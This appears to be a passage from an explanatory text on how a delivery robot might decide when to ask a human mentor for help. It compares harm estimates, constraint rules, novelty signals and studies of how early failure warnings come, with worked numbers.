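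A network counts towards this share when the probability it gives is above a set level. For example, none of five networks might predict a catastrophe in the first two steps, one might in the third and three might in the fourth. Then g is 0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. CARL subtracts a multiple of g from the plan's expected reward, so it favours safer plans. A robot with a mentor could instead ask for help if even its best plan had a high g. At ten steps a second, the plan would have to cover at least 45 steps to give 4.5 seconds' warning.

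Zhang and colleagues trained CARL on simulated cars up to 0.10 units wide and tested it on cars up to 0.20 wide. With the widest car, CARL got around the corner, while the other methods hit the edge of the road on nearly every attempt. CARL did less well at balancing a pole on a moving cart. The training poles were shorter than 0.8 units, and with poles of 1.5 units or longer, nearly every method failed on every attempt, although CARL kept the pole up longer than the others.

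In all these tests the danger came from a change in the agent's own body or the object it was handling, and nothing approached from outside. The simulated car's inputs were its own position, speed and steering angle, so its harm estimate, like the delivery robot's novelty score, could not have responded to a second car.

CARL also needs labels that show which states are catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues tested a label-free version, which averages the worst half of the predicted rewards. On a running robot with a disabled front foot, it earned a reward of about 750, compared with 1,400 for the version with labels. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also trains on labelled successes and failures, and combines an estimate of present risk with a prediction of the risk that would follow a proposed action. That prediction would matter for the delivery robot because "go" and "wait" carry very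 different risks on the same street.

Harm estimates also cause false alarms. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained a classifier to block moves into lava on a five-by-five grid. The classifier made catastrophes less common in layouts the agent had not seen. But an agent trained on more than 100 layouts reached its goal less often with the classifier than without it, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

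A designer can also write down the danger as a rule. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, use rules that connect the state q that the robot directly controls with the state z that it does not. To keep a robot at least a distance η from a moving obstacle, the rule is

k(q, z) = η − distance(q, z) ≤ 0.

The value of k can change because the robot moves or because the obstacle moves:

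dk/dt = (∂k/∂q) × dq/dt + (∂k/∂z) × dz/dt.

The method, ATACOM, chooses actions that compensate for the last term, which is the obstacle's contribution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) explains that the original version had no such term because it defined every rule on the controllable state alone.

The delivery robot can't back away from the car fast enough, because the car is travelling at 15 metres a second and the robot's top speed is 1 metre a second. But the robot can still use the rule to decide when to ask. If η is 1.5 metres, the car is 90 metres away and the robot is almost stationary, the car will break the rule in (90 − 1.5)/15 = 5.9 seconds. If the robot asks when this time falls below 5 seconds, it sends the request when the car is 76.5 metres away, 5.1 seconds before contact, which leaves 0.6 seconds to spare. The calculation works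 equally well however often the robot has seen the car before.

It requires a good estimate of the car's speed. Liu and colleagues suggest computing an uncontrollable object's speed from successive positions or with a separate estimator. If two positions taken 0.1 seconds apart can each be wrong by up to half a metre, the speed can be wrong by up to 10 metres a second. The car might then appear to be travelling at only 5 metres a second and to be nearly 18 seconds away. Taking the positions a full second apart reduces the largest error to 1 metre a second, but uses up most of the 1.5 seconds the robot has for asking.

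This rule also causes false alarms. When the robot stands safely on the kerb, its distance to an oncoming car shrinks almost as fast as it would in the middle of the street, so the robot would ask about nearly every car. A better rule would use the car's predicted path. Either way, the designer has to specify the rule in advance, and a rule about cars doesn't cover other hazards, such as a loose horse.

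### Asking when either signal is high

A harm estimate can catch familiar dangers, and novelty can catch ones the estimate wasn't trained on, so the robot could ask for help when either signal is high. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses both novelty and risk to decide when a robot should hand over to a person, while keeping human help within a set limit.

This example uses invented numbers for 100 hours of deliveries. The robot meets 40 familiar cars that would hit it and 10 unfamiliar hazards, such as a loose horse. It also meets 200 unfamiliar but harmless sights, such as a street band, and 1,000 familiar cars that pass safely. A novelty score based on the whole image rises in time for 5 per cent of the dangerous cars and 80 per cent of the unfamiliar hazards. It also rises for 80 per cent of the harmless sights and 1 per cent of the passing cars. The harm estimate rises in time for 90 per cent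 of the dangerous cars and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar hazards, and it also rises for 5 per cent of the harmless sights and 4 per cent of the passing cars.

If the two signals fail independently, the chance that both miss a dangerous car is 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5 per cent. The combined rule catches the other 90.5 per cent, or 36.2 out of 40 cars on average. The same method gives the other rows.

| In 100 hours | Number | Novelty high | Harm estimate high | Either high |
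|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar car that would hit the robot | 40 | 2 | 36 | 36.2 |
| Unfamiliar hazard | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Unfamiliar but harmless sight | 200 | 160 | 10 | 162 |
| Familiar car that passes safely | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 49.6 |
| **Dangers missed** | | 40 | 12 | 5.4 |
| **False alarms** | | 170 | 50 | 211.6 |

The combined rule misses the fewest dangers but causes the most false alarms, about two an hour. Only about one request in six concerns a real danger. Compared with the harm estimate alone, the combined rule catches 6.6 more dangers and adds 161.6 false alarms, or about 24 for each extra danger caught. At 3 seconds per answer, those 24 take the mentor a little over a minute, which seems worthwhile to avoid a collision. The tradeoff would be worse if frequent false alarms made the mentor careless.

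The robot could instead ask only when both signals are high. This would cut the false alarms to 8.4, but it would catch only 3.4 of the 50 dangers.

The combined rule helps only if the two signals fail in different situations. If both use features that leave out the car, both miss it. The same happens if they share a camera and its lens is dirty. Using a distance sensor for the harm estimate would make such shared failures less likely.

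### How early real warnings come

The example assumed that each signal rises in time, which is hard to achieve in practice. Kenton and colleagues ran an early test of warning time with five agents that they had trained separately on a simplified version of CoinRun, in which lava was the only danger. Each agent estimates its future reward, and the warning score is

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the average of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are adjustable weights. A low average suggests danger, and a large standard deviation suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.

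Kenton and colleagues measured how well this score predicted falls into lava on 1,000 new levels. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, including the disagreement σ improved predictions of a fall at the next step. It helped less with predicting falls within the next ten steps, and even less when the agents had trained on more levels.

A warning one step ahead comes too late even in the game, because the character is already in the air and cannot avoid the lava. To be useful, the request has to come before the jump. For the delivery robot, ten steps would be one second, far short of 4.5 seconds. The lava also stays in one place, so the experiment does not show how well disagreement predicts danger from something that moves towards the agent.

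*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison on YRC-Bench, the benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert. It tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, training and evaluating more than 2,600 policies for when to hand over. Each method's score was the reward it earned minus a penalty for using the expert's help. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods based on the agent's confidence in its own action did significantly better than the distance-based anomaly score in 10 of the 19 environments.

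Danesh and colleagues also trained a program directly on the test tasks to learn when to hand over control. In 15 of the 19 environments, it did better when its inputs included the raw observations than when it had only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This fits the earlier CoinRun result, in which a program given the raw images asked for help at the coin and a program given only the features did not. The benchmark measures reward but does not report how long before a failure each request came. Its experts are programs that can take over at once, so a late request does less harm than it would with a human mentor.

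Research on predicting robot failures has paid more attention to timing. *ActProbe* (2026) monitors only a robot's planned movements, including how much they change from one plan to the next. It improved a combined measure of accuracy and earliness by an average of 12.7 per cent over other detectors, and its strongest competitor could not detect a failure until it happened. But planned movements can warn of a car only if the network that plans them responds to the car. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds that detectors calibrated only under their original conditions can warn late or not at all when the conditions change.

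Some apparent early warnings may reflect only elapsed time. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) re-examined FIPER, a failure predictor that combines RND on image features with a measure of uncertainty about the robot's actions. They compared it with a clock that uses no sensors and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that cause no alarm. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column includes only attempts still running after a quarter of the maximum time, and the clock also scores 0.5 on these.

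| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER after a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | too few cases |

The clock does well because successful attempts end when they succeed, while failed ones often continue to the time limit. A late alarm therefore identifies the failures without predicting them. On a measure that penalizes late alarms, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks.

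In a separate test with 1,248 attempts, Li and colleagues measured how much camera images helped when added to information about the robot's own state and actions. The images raised the probability that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one by 0.0035, well below the 0.02 they had decided in advance would count as useful. They conclude that nobody has yet established that such monitors give useful warning when a failure begins. However, these robots were handling objects, and a camera may add more when the danger is a car.

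The tests closest to the delivery robot's situation involve robots moving among people. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had three general-purpose models classify the situations in 34,912 labelled camera frames, taken from indoor and outdoor recordings, as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. They then sorted the warnings into useful, too early, too late and missed. Qwen classified situations best overall, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several set-ups, so the most accurate model would not necessarily give the mentor the most time to answer.
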